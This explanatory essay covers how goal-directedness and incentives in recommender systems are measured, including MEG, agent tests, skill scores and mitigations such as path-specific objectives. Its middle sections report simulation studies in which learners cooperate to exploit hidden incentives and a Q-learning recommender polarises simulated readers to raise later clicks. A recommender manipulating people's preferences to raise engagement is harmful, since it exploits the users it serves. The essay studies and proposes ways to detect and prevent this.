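Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the option chosen, and the expectation is the average utility of that option in that situation. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score comes from the value of β that best predicts the real policy π:

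$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

The second term is the log probability of picking any one of the *n* options at random. For a sequence of decisions, the measure adds up the differences, and each policy in the family also accounts for later utility.

Suppose that Ana prefers a chess video, Ben prefers a cookery video, and each clicks only on the preferred one. They open the app equally often, and the ranker shows each of them the preferred video 90% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 9, about 2.2, which also gives the preferred video a probability of 90%. The average log probability of the ranker's choices is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. For a random guess it is ln 0.5 = −0.693. So

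$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{clicks}} = 0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$$

or about 0.37 nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.37 nats per choice, 20 choices would typically favour the click goal over random choice by about 1,600 to 1.

The measure has several useful properties:

- Multiplying the utility function by a constant other than zero, or adding a constant, changes nothing. If both users clicked 30% of the time on the preferred video and 10% on the other, the score would still be 0.37.
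- For one choice among *n* options, the score runs from 0 for a random policy to ln *n* for one that always takes a uniquely best option. The maximum is 0.69 with two videos and 6.2 with 500, so scores from feeds with different numbers of candidates are hard to compare.
- A system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect.

The measure gives the worst possible policy the same score as the best, because β can be negative. A ranker that showed Ana and Ben the wrong video 90% of the time would also get 0.37 for clicks. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance could fix this problem.

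### Rival goals

The same ranker can also get a high score for a goal nobody gave it. Suppose each video exists in a long and a short version, and the app happens to offer Ana the long chess video and the short cookery video, while Ben gets the reverse. Each user's preferred video is then always the longer one. "Show long videos" predicts the same choices as "get clicks", so it also scores 0.37, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish the two goals.

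Now suppose the chess video is the longer one for both users. The ranker shows the long video to Ana 90% of the time and to Ben 10% of the time. A system that pursued only length would treat both users alike, so assuming that goal predicts the ranker's choices no better than a coin toss. The score for length falls to 0, while the score for clicks stays at 0.37. An analyst who wants to find out which goal a ranker is pursuing therefore has to find or create situations in which the rival goals favour different choices.

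The score also depends on the mix of users. If Ana opened the app three times as often as Ben, the ranker would show the long video 70% of the time, and length would score 0.08 even though the ranker had not changed. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG describes behaviour only in observed situations, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations.

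Some possible goals are hard to distinguish even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision is connected to a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. If a feed's choices were related to advertising revenue only through clicks, its score for clicks would be at least as high as its score for revenue. A high score for clicks would therefore not rule out revenue as the goal.

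The analyst's choice of outcome can also make the result trivial. If the outcome is the policy's own output, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function will always favour exactly what it did. A chronological feed, for example, would get the maximum score for the goal of listing items in chronological order. It makes more sense to measure an effect of the output, such as clicks, although a low score may then only mean that the analyst measured the wrong thing.

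When the goal is unknown, the method can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender suspected of trying to influence users' preferences in an unknown direction. Their experiments used a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score of the best policy for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The search still found a goal that scored about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better. A search on a feed trained for watch time might likewise find that "show videos from these twenty channels" fits the feed's behavior best.

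### Would the policy adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a test should consider more than what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop anything. They also point out that the method of Orseau and colleagues gives little basis for identifying a goal when there are few possible behaviours. With two users and two videos, for instance, the rule "chess for Ana, cookery for Ben" is about as short as a description of any goal.

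Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Because the floor is icy, the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left once it has learned of the change.

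The full test has four steps:

1. Change how an outcome comes about, such as where the cheese tends to be. Keep the change in place over many trials so that the system has a chance to learn about it.
2. When behaviour has settled, check whether the policy has changed.
3. Repeat the comparison with the system's actions cut off from their effects. If the system was adapting because of those effects, it should no longer respond.
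4. Cut the outcome off from its own later effects. If the policy still responds to changes in the outcome, the system values it for its own sake. The mouse fails this step for its position, since it stops caring about the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, assuming, among other things, that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes and that agents respond to them optimally.

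A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not.

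A frozen ranker is like the thermostat. Suppose a fault stops chess videos from loading, and people learn not to click on them. The network's parameters and the value model's weights stay the same, so the same request still produces the same list. If the operator retrains the ranker, the new log contains few clicks on chess, so the next version predicts fewer and moves chess down the list. On this account, any goal belongs to the ranker and its retraining together.

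If Ana ignores several chess videos, even a frozen ranker may start to show her cookery videos because her history has changed. An experimenter who looked only at her screen could mistake this for a change in the ranker's policy.

### An experiment on a feed

An operator could run Kenton and colleagues' test on real users. It would need two groups of videos, A and B, that have been about equally popular and that the ranker can distinguish, for instance by a category label. For some users, videos in group A would take three seconds longer to start, and for others, videos in group B would. This would change what happens when the ranker shows a video, but the ranker's inputs would not include the delay.

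In each of these conditions, some users would get a frozen ranker and others a version that the operator retrains only on their own clicks. A third group would get a ranker retrained on clicks that the operator has randomly shuffled among the videos shown. Shuffling applies the cut-off from step 3, because the ranker's choices no longer affect the clicks it learns from. This group should be small because its users would get poor recommendations.

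The operator would retrain until the lists settle, then run the same stored requests, with the same user histories, through every version. This removes the complication about Ana's history, since any difference between the lists must come from the policy.

| Version | When group A is slow | When group B is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No change | No change |
| Retrained on real clicks | Shows less of A | Shows less of B |
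| Retrained on shuffled clicks | No preference between A and B | No preference between A and B |

If the results matched the table, the ranker with retraining would count as an agent and the frozen ranker would not. Staff would have to avoid adjusting the weights during the experiment, because otherwise the results would reflect the operator's behavior as well as the ranker's.

A second change could show whether the system is pursuing clicks or watch time. If videos in group A played in full inside the feed, people could watch them without tapping, so clicks would fall while minutes watched would not. A system pursuing clicks should then recommend group A less, but one pursuing watch time should not.

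The result for retraining is less secure than it appears in the table. Suppose the operator leaves the clicks alone and breaks a different link, showing everyone random videos whatever the ranker chooses. An ordinary next-click predictor would still learn from the log that slow videos get fewer clicks, and would still rank them lower even though its ranking no longer affected anybody, so it would fail step 3. A reinforcement learner rewarded according to its own choices would earn the same reward for every choice, and would have no incentive to adapt. Whether the retrained predictor is an agent therefore depends on whether the experimenter treats "what the ranker chose" and "what the user saw" as one variable or two. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes. Using two variables makes the test stricter and puts the boundary roughly where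 Butlin does, between learning to predict and learning from consequences.

### Can any such measure be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that data on a system's behaviour can't settle which goal it is pursuing, mainly because one can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese now but not tomorrow. A feed might pursue clicks, clicks from subscribers, or clicks that lead to an advert. Each extra condition creates a rival goal that may fit the existing data equally well.

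They also object that the usual formal models treat everything outside the system as a passive environment. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one moves away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Models that include this kind of reasoning quickly become too large to compute. Feeds have this problem too, because users adapt to the ranking, as some did on X by writing posts to attract replies.

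Finally, Dennett's approach allows several interpretations of one system to be equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, not a property of the system alone. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) supports this conclusion mathematically. It shows that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial, and that many have several. For example, a chronological feed behaves exactly like a system that wants clicks and believes that people always click on the newest post.

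One possible test is to look for a goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence that goals can't be found inside networks, because two networks can do the same thing with very different weights, and the classifier had no data from the networks while they were running.

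In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of an open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it found its way through grids to a target square. From this activity they could recover a rough map of where the model and the target were, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. A ranker might similarly keep favouring a type of thumbnail that no longer attracts clicks, and observing the ranker only under normal conditions would not reveal this.

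The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that these measures are relative but not arbitrary. Anyone who uses the same data, candidate goal, possible choices and mix of users will get 0.37 for the ranker in the example. Likewise, whether a retrained ranker moves away from the slow videos doesn't depend on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative to an observer, but they argue that the influence of the observer's starting assumptions fades as evidence accumulates, at least if the list of possible explanations is broad enough.

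The reply also applies to the interpretation that a chronological feed wants clicks and believes everyone clicks on the newest post. McGregor and colleagues allow the goal and the believed environment to vary together, which makes such interpretations easy to find. MEG and the test of Kenton and colleagues use the real environment. If people stopped clicking on new posts, the feed would still show the newest posts first, and anyone who still thought it wanted clicks would have to say that no evidence could change its beliefs.

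This defence covers comparative claims, such as "for these users, clicks predict the ranker's choices better than watch time does". It does not show that the system has one true goal, since there will always be more detailed alternatives that nobody has tested. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Arghal and colleagues add that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the system acts optimally and that the experimenter can redesign its environment.

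None of these researchers tested a deployed ranker. Rajcic and Søgaard used small networks, the other experiments used grid worlds, and Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples on paper, including a recommender that optimises a model of its user. An operator may have run similar tests privately, since it has the users, the logs and the ability to retrain. Outsiders could run made-up requests through the small version of its ranker that X released in May 2026. They could then compare rival hypotheses about the frozen policy's goal, but they would have no real users whose clicks could retrain the model, so they could not find out whether the larger system adapts.

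## Whether ranking systems have an incentive to change their users

A ranking system's score depends on its users as well as on its choices, so in principle it could raise the score by changing the users. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains that a recommender can do well by making people's preferences more predictable instead of catering to the preferences they have. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) adds that Russell was concerned with reinforcement learning in particular, because it can account for how today's recommendations affect a user's later interests.

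Suppose Clara opens a video app 100 times. On each visit she is equally likely to want football, cookery or news, and she clicks only if the top video matches. The app can expect about 33 clicks whatever it puts first. Now suppose it shows her slow football documentaries on the first 20 visits. She clicks on only 10% of them, but they leave her wanting football on 80% of her later visits. If the app keeps putting football first, it can expect 2 clicks from the first 20 visits and 64 from the other 80. It would double its clicks without getting any better at finding out what she wants.

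A real system would change its users' tastes to get more clicks only if what the feed shows can change those tastes and the new tastes produce more clicks. Its training must also reward it for clicks that come much later, and the system must find the strategy. The experiments on this question are all simulations published between 2020 and 2023. They show which kinds of training can produce the behaviour, but they involved no real users and cannot show how common it is.

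### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three claims that "has an incentive" can make in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

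In Clara's case there is an incentive to change her tastes, because doing so yields 66 clicks instead of 33. A next-click predictor would not learn this, since nothing in its training connects a documentary on the first visit with a click on the fiftieth. A reinforcement learner might, depending on how heavily it discounts future clicks. If each visit counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, changing her tastes with documentaries yields 1.9 discounted clicks, while ordinary recommendations yield 3.3. If the factor is 0.99, changing her tastes yields 38 and ordinary recommendations yield 21. Even then, the learner might have too little data to detect the connection, or might gain more by improving its predictions.

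A system can also change its audience without changing anybody's mind. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. A recommender's measured performance might improve as a result, because the remaining readers are easier to predict. The researchers call any change in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause "auto-induced distributional shift", and they do not regard it as bad in itself. A good collision alarm, for example, changes the data it receives by preventing collisions.

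Having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to keep them fixed. Having no incentive is often better, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Two very simple tests

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is hidden from it or because the learner is bad at the task. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

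One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Each time a program defects, it gains half a point now but loses a whole point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that only the current reward should count. A program therefore passes the test if it mostly defects. A program that cooperates is responding to an incentive its designers meant to hide.

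Ordinary learners passed the test, but large populations often failed it when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, even though the reward stayed the same. This method trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to cooperate improves its own situation, scores well when the copying happens, and so spreads through the population. Larger populations and more frequent copying both raised the failure rate.

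The other test showed the same effect in a pure prediction task. A program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first, its error on that number rises by more than 0.25 on average, and the second number becomes easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this, while those trained with population-based training often did.

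Two further experiments suggest why. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with another method of adjusting the learners from outside, cooperation appeared only if this method added up rewards over more than one round. So selection over a longer period can reveal the incentive even if each learner is short-sighted. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, with no outside selection and a discount factor of zero. It still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. The program rarely switched moves, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated the round before, and it credited the current move with some of the benefit of the previous one.

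Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee that future rewards won't affect a system's behavior. The same problem could arise when an operator keeps a one-step ranker but chooses between versions by how many users they retain. If each version serves its own group of users for long enough to change them, the comparison credits the version for that change, much as the copying step does. The analogy is imperfect because an operator probably compares fewer versions, over periods that are shorter relative to the time users take to change, and its staff can reject a version for other reasons.

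### Drift in a simulated feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. At each step, the simulation picks a user, and more loyal types of user are more likely to be picked. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses a type of article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article based on their interests. Users of the same type then become more or less loyal depending on how much they like the top article's topic, and their interest in that topic always increases.

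The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Each population had 20 learners, copying happened every 10 steps, and the score was prediction accuracy. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the users' interests also changed faster and ended up further from where they started. The mix of users changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

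The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so its existence proves nothing about people. They found that changing the training method increased it, but only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the drift. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on that mix changing faster than individual users' interests.

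Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This context swapping worked well in the two simple tests but not in the simulated feed. Even in the simple tests, some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A recommender that polarises its users

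Kasirzadeh and Evans thought that these experiments differed too much from the reinforcement learning that platforms had begun to use. They defined user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its recommendations, as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. To test whether a standard method would learn to do this, they trained a Q-learning system on simulated readers of political news.

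The system makes 30 recommendations to each reader, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. Of the five kinds of reader, the strongly left-wing one starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds of article. Showing partisan readers articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

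For left-wing readers, the system learned a policy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist articles and used the responses to infer the reader's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these readers seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which these readers now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing readers. It had no useful way of influencing centrists, so it recommended what they already liked.

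A rough calculation shows how the middle phase could increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles raise the strongly left-wing reader's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. Showing them instead of left-wing articles loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks. If 15 left-wing articles follow, the higher chance of clicking adds 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 expected clicks.

The system used the same strategy on four kinds of reader not included in its training, and it learned much the same policy each time the researchers retrained it. They chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because a more realistic deep-learning version might have missed the strategy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the incentive existed and could be revealed than it is that a large commercial system would act on it.

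A crude policy that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best, got about as much engagement as the trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system learned to polarise people even though a policy not designed to do so would have worked almost as well. But it also means that deliberate polarisation added little to engagement, even in a simulation designed to make it possible, so an operator in that position could forbid it and lose little engagement. The random phase would show about three opposing articles on average, so even the crude policy must have polarised some readers by accident.

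### Forecasting the shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that an operator should forecast how a new policy would change people's preferences before releasing it. The operator would train a model on records of what earlier policies showed people and what those people chose. At each step, the model estimates the person's current preferences and uses that estimate to predict the next choice. The operator can then run the new policy on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

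To judge whether a change is worrying, they compare it with "safe shifts", which are changes that the operator has some reason to trust. One candidate is no change at all from a person's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur under a recommender that picked at random, which they use as a rough substitute for how people would change without a recommender's influence. The distance from a safe shift is

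$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* describes the item that the person chooses at time *t*, *u<sub>t</sub>* is the person's preferences under the new policy, and *u<sub>t</sub>*<sup>safe</sup> is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. Each product measures how much engagement the item would produce. *D* is large if people engage with items that they would have cared little for had their preferences developed in the safe way.

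Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences moved towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users in some regions of the space of possible preferences chose more predictably, which gave a recommender a reason to move people there. The researchers trained a one-step policy and a reinforcement learner, first for engagement alone and then with penalties for departing from the two safe shifts. They gave the resulting engagement under each set of preferences, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

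| Policy | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary reinforcement learner got the most engagement, but the items its users ended up choosing had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. Penalties fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised policies' totals are high partly by definition, because the researchers trained them to maximise a combination of the same three quantities.

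The one-step policy also shifted people's preferences, though less. It had no incentive to shift them for the sake of later clicks. This is one reason why a measured shift alone cannot show that a system was aiming to cause it.

These figures come from training and evaluation with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real operator would have to rely on the learned model. That model overestimated the sum for the ordinary reinforcement learner, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, which made the unpenalised policy look safer than it was. Its estimate for the penalised policy was still much higher, at 14.87.

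Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive to change preferences would affect what reinforcement learning does, and they warn that real settings may differ. Their method also assumes that the operator knows roughly how preferences lead to choices. A random feed is a questionable standard for natural change. If someone discovers jazz through a good recommendation, her preferences depart from both safe shifts, and the method would penalise the policy that introduced her to it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measures will sometimes penalise harmless changes. In 2022 they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences on real platforms "has yet to be measured".

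### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to look for an incentive in a system's design, without first building a simulated world and training a system in it. The method uses a causal influence diagram, which marks the system's decision, the utility it is trying to maximise, and other relevant variables, with arrows showing which affect which. In a diagram of a feed, arrows run from the posts it shows to the user's later opinions, from those opinions to clicks, and from the posts directly to clicks.

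The system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a way of gaining utility. Formally, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision *d*,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

given what the system knows when it decides. The right-hand side is the expected utility under the optimal policy. On the left, the system makes the same decision, but the variable *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*. Suppose the best list for clicks contains several angry posts and gets 6 clicks on average. If the same list would get only 4 clicks from a reader with the opinions that a calm list would have left her with, the list gains part of its clicks by affecting her opinions, and the incentive exists.

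Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over *X* exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. In the feed's diagram, the user's later opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions don't, because the feed can't change them. Side effects that don't affect the utility aren't on such a path either. If the list that gets the most clicks also keeps people up late, but tiredness doesn't affect their clicks, the system has no incentive to make them tired.

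The test needs no data on how strongly one thing affects another, so an engineer can apply it before building anything. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a strong incentive from a negligible one. Its result also depends on the arrows being drawn correctly. In Krueger's terms, the test determines whether an incentive is present, but not whether a particular learning method would reveal it.

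### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose an objective that would remove the recommender's incentive to change a user's opinions. The operator trains a separate model of the user's preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, whether or not the user actually clicks. Changing her opinions then doesn't increase the reward, because the reward no longer depends on them. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts that the model predicts she will click.

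This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system showed it alone. If the model has learned how earlier posts change people's reactions to later ones, its predictions will again include that influence.

Kenton and colleagues raise this objection. In practice, operators usually train such models on past clicks, which already reflect how people respond to what they see. Suppose reading one angry post makes people more likely to click on the next. The log records the pattern, and the model learns to predict more clicks on angry posts from anyone who has just read one. A recommender that uses this model to plan a sequence of posts can get more clicks by starting with an angry post. If people stopped reacting this way, a newly trained model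 would predict something else, and the recommender would adapt. By the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, this means that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way.

The original diagram looks the same whichever way the operator trains the model. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that such diagrams are unreliable unless they also show how each part of the system came to work as it does. They criticize the diagram more than the remedy, since they grant that Everitt and colleagues probably had the safer kind of model in mind.

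X's feed ranks posts by predicted reactions, but it has not adopted the remedy, because its predictor is trained on data from people whom earlier versions of the feed have influenced. Its incentive to change users is limited because it predicts only their immediate reactions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also raise a practical difficulty. If the operator freezes the model of a user's preferences and she later becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own, the recommender will keep showing her too little political content. If the operator keeps updating the model from her behaviour, the recommender can influence the model by influencing her. The operator would need to tell natural changes from induced ones, and nobody had a reliable way to do that.

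### Ignoring gains from changed tastes

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea of rewarding predicted clicks. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Political beliefs are their main example. Instead of specifying which beliefs are good, the designer trains the system to ignore any reward it would gain by changing them. An ordinary objective values an action *a* by the utility that follows from all its effects. A path-specific objective uses

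$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\right]$$

where *Z* is the delicate state and *Z<sub>ā</sub>* is what it would have been under some default action *ā*. The action keeps the credit for everything it achieves by other routes.

For Clara's app, the default might be a feed that leaves her tastes as they are. The documentaries still get 2 clicks over the first 20 visits, but the app must count clicks on the remaining 80 visits as if she still wanted football only a third of the time, which gives 27. The plan's total falls to 29 clicks, less than the 33 the app can get without the plan.

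Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot-like agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long route is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it responds to where the person actually is. A recommender of this kind could adapt if Clara took up football on her own, as long as it based each decision on her current tastes. This partly answers the objection about outdated models.

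They then tested the method in the news simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 100 random seeds. The learners still trained on real clicks, but the score used to choose which learners to copy now measured success as if users' interests had not responded to the recommendations. One version of the score used the users' initial interests, another used the interests they would have had under random recommendations, and a third used interests predicted by a simple rule for how interests normally develop.

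All three versions reduced the drift in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics, so it strengthens those interests whether or not it has an incentive to. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but produced more of it by the end, apparently because it made the learners more accurate.

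Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if their preferences are stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to change them harmfully. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many directions. But they also point out that if the content that most interests people with a certain outlook also radicalises them, a recommender will radicalise them just by giving them what they like. An operator that wants to prevent this would have to measure and penalise the shift in preferences directly, as Carroll and colleagues propose.

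Using path-specific objectives on a real platform would also be difficult. Experiments alone cannot measure the quantity these objectives require for effects beyond a single step, because no real person sees one sequence of posts while having the tastes that another sequence would have produced. The operator therefore has to rely on a simulation or on strong assumptions. It also has to observe people's beliefs, at least in part, and decide which states count as delicate, which is a moral judgement.

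### Distinguishing an aim from a side effect

A field experiment that compares two feeds can show that one of them changes people's attitudes or viewing. Showing that the system chose its recommendations to cause that change would also take evidence about how it came to make those choices.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This criterion is close to what is needed, but it may be too broad. Suppose viewers watch five football clips in a row, and the clips increase their interest in football. Even a simple next-click predictor would learn to predict a click on a sixth. In a world without that effect, it would learn a lower probability and might show cookery instead. The criterion could therefore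 count the predictor as exploiting user tampering, even though changing viewers' tastes did not help it meet its objective.

A stricter experiment would let a recommender influence its users but not reward it for that influence. An operator could train two versions of a long-horizon recommender on comparable groups of users and reward the first in the normal way. For the second, the operator would calculate the reward for later visits from similar users who had seen a random feed in the meantime. The operator would then give both versions the same stored user histories and compare their recommendations.

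If the normally rewarded version were aiming to change people's tastes, it should recommend more of the items that change them, even when those items get fewer clicks at the time. The Q-learning system did this when it recommended right-wing articles to left-wing readers. Exploration by a bandit algorithm can look similar, but it should fade as the system learns about the items, whereas a recommender that was aiming to change tastes would continue for as long as doing so increased its reward.

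The operator would also have to check that tastes had changed. It could do this by showing everyone the same small set of randomly chosen items at the start and end of the experiment. It couldn't use clicks on the ranked lists, because the lists differ. If both versions produced the same lists and people's tastes still changed, the recommender would be causing the change without aiming at it.

For a one-step ranker, the comparison would have to include how the operator chooses between versions, because selection over longer periods revealed the hidden incentive in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. At X, any such incentive would probably have to enter when staff adjust the weights or decide which version to keep, and the published code does not show how they make those decisions.

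## What it means for a ranking system to be competent

A ranking system's competence is separate from whether it has a goal, because it can be very good at producing a result nobody intended or poor at the task its engineers trained it for.

Competence is how well a system achieves a stated result, for stated people, under stated conditions, compared with a stated alternative (the baseline). "This app is good at recommending films" doesn't specify most of these. A complete claim would be that, on weekday evenings, the app's top row is more likely than a row of the ten most popular films to give people who have subscribed for a year a film they finish. The claim might be false for people who subscribed yesterday, because the app has no history for them, or if the baseline were a friend's advice.

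### The skill score

Weather forecasters have a standard way of making such comparisons. A forecaster in a desert who predicts a dry day every day will nearly always be right, so a high rate of correct forecasts proves little. Forecasters therefore use a skill score, which *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a proportion of the gain that a perfect forecast would achieve. For a ranking system, the equivalent is

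$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{system} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best attainable} - \text{baseline}}$$

A system that matches the baseline scores 0, one that does as well as possible scores 1 (or 100%), and one that does worse than the baseline scores below 0.

Suppose an app offers each visitor a row of ten films and counts the visit as a success if the visitor watches one. A random row succeeds on 10% of visits, the ten most popular films on 40%, the app's row on 42%, and the best possible row on 50%. Against random choice, the app's skill is (42 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 80%. Against the popular films, it is (42 − 40) ÷ (50 − 40) = 20%. An operator could truthfully advertise the 80%, even though showing everyone the same popular films would achieve 30 of the app's 32 percentage points over chance.

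The best attainable success rate is hard to know, but it is below 100% because some people open the app and then decide to go to bed. Using 100% as the ceiling would lower the app's measured skill to 36% against random choice and 3% against the popular films.

One practical substitute is the best result any known method has achieved on the same data. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2022) compared ten methods with random and most-popular lists on public datasets, tuning every method the same way. It scored each list of ten items from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting items the user liked near the top. The table converts some of these results into skill scores, taking the best method on each dataset as the ceiling.

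| Method | Films, against random | Films, against most popular | Music, against random | Music, against most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (1994) | 94% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Matrix factorisation, BPRMF (2009) | 81% | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Neural network, NeuMF (2017) | 82% | 67% | 66% | 60% |

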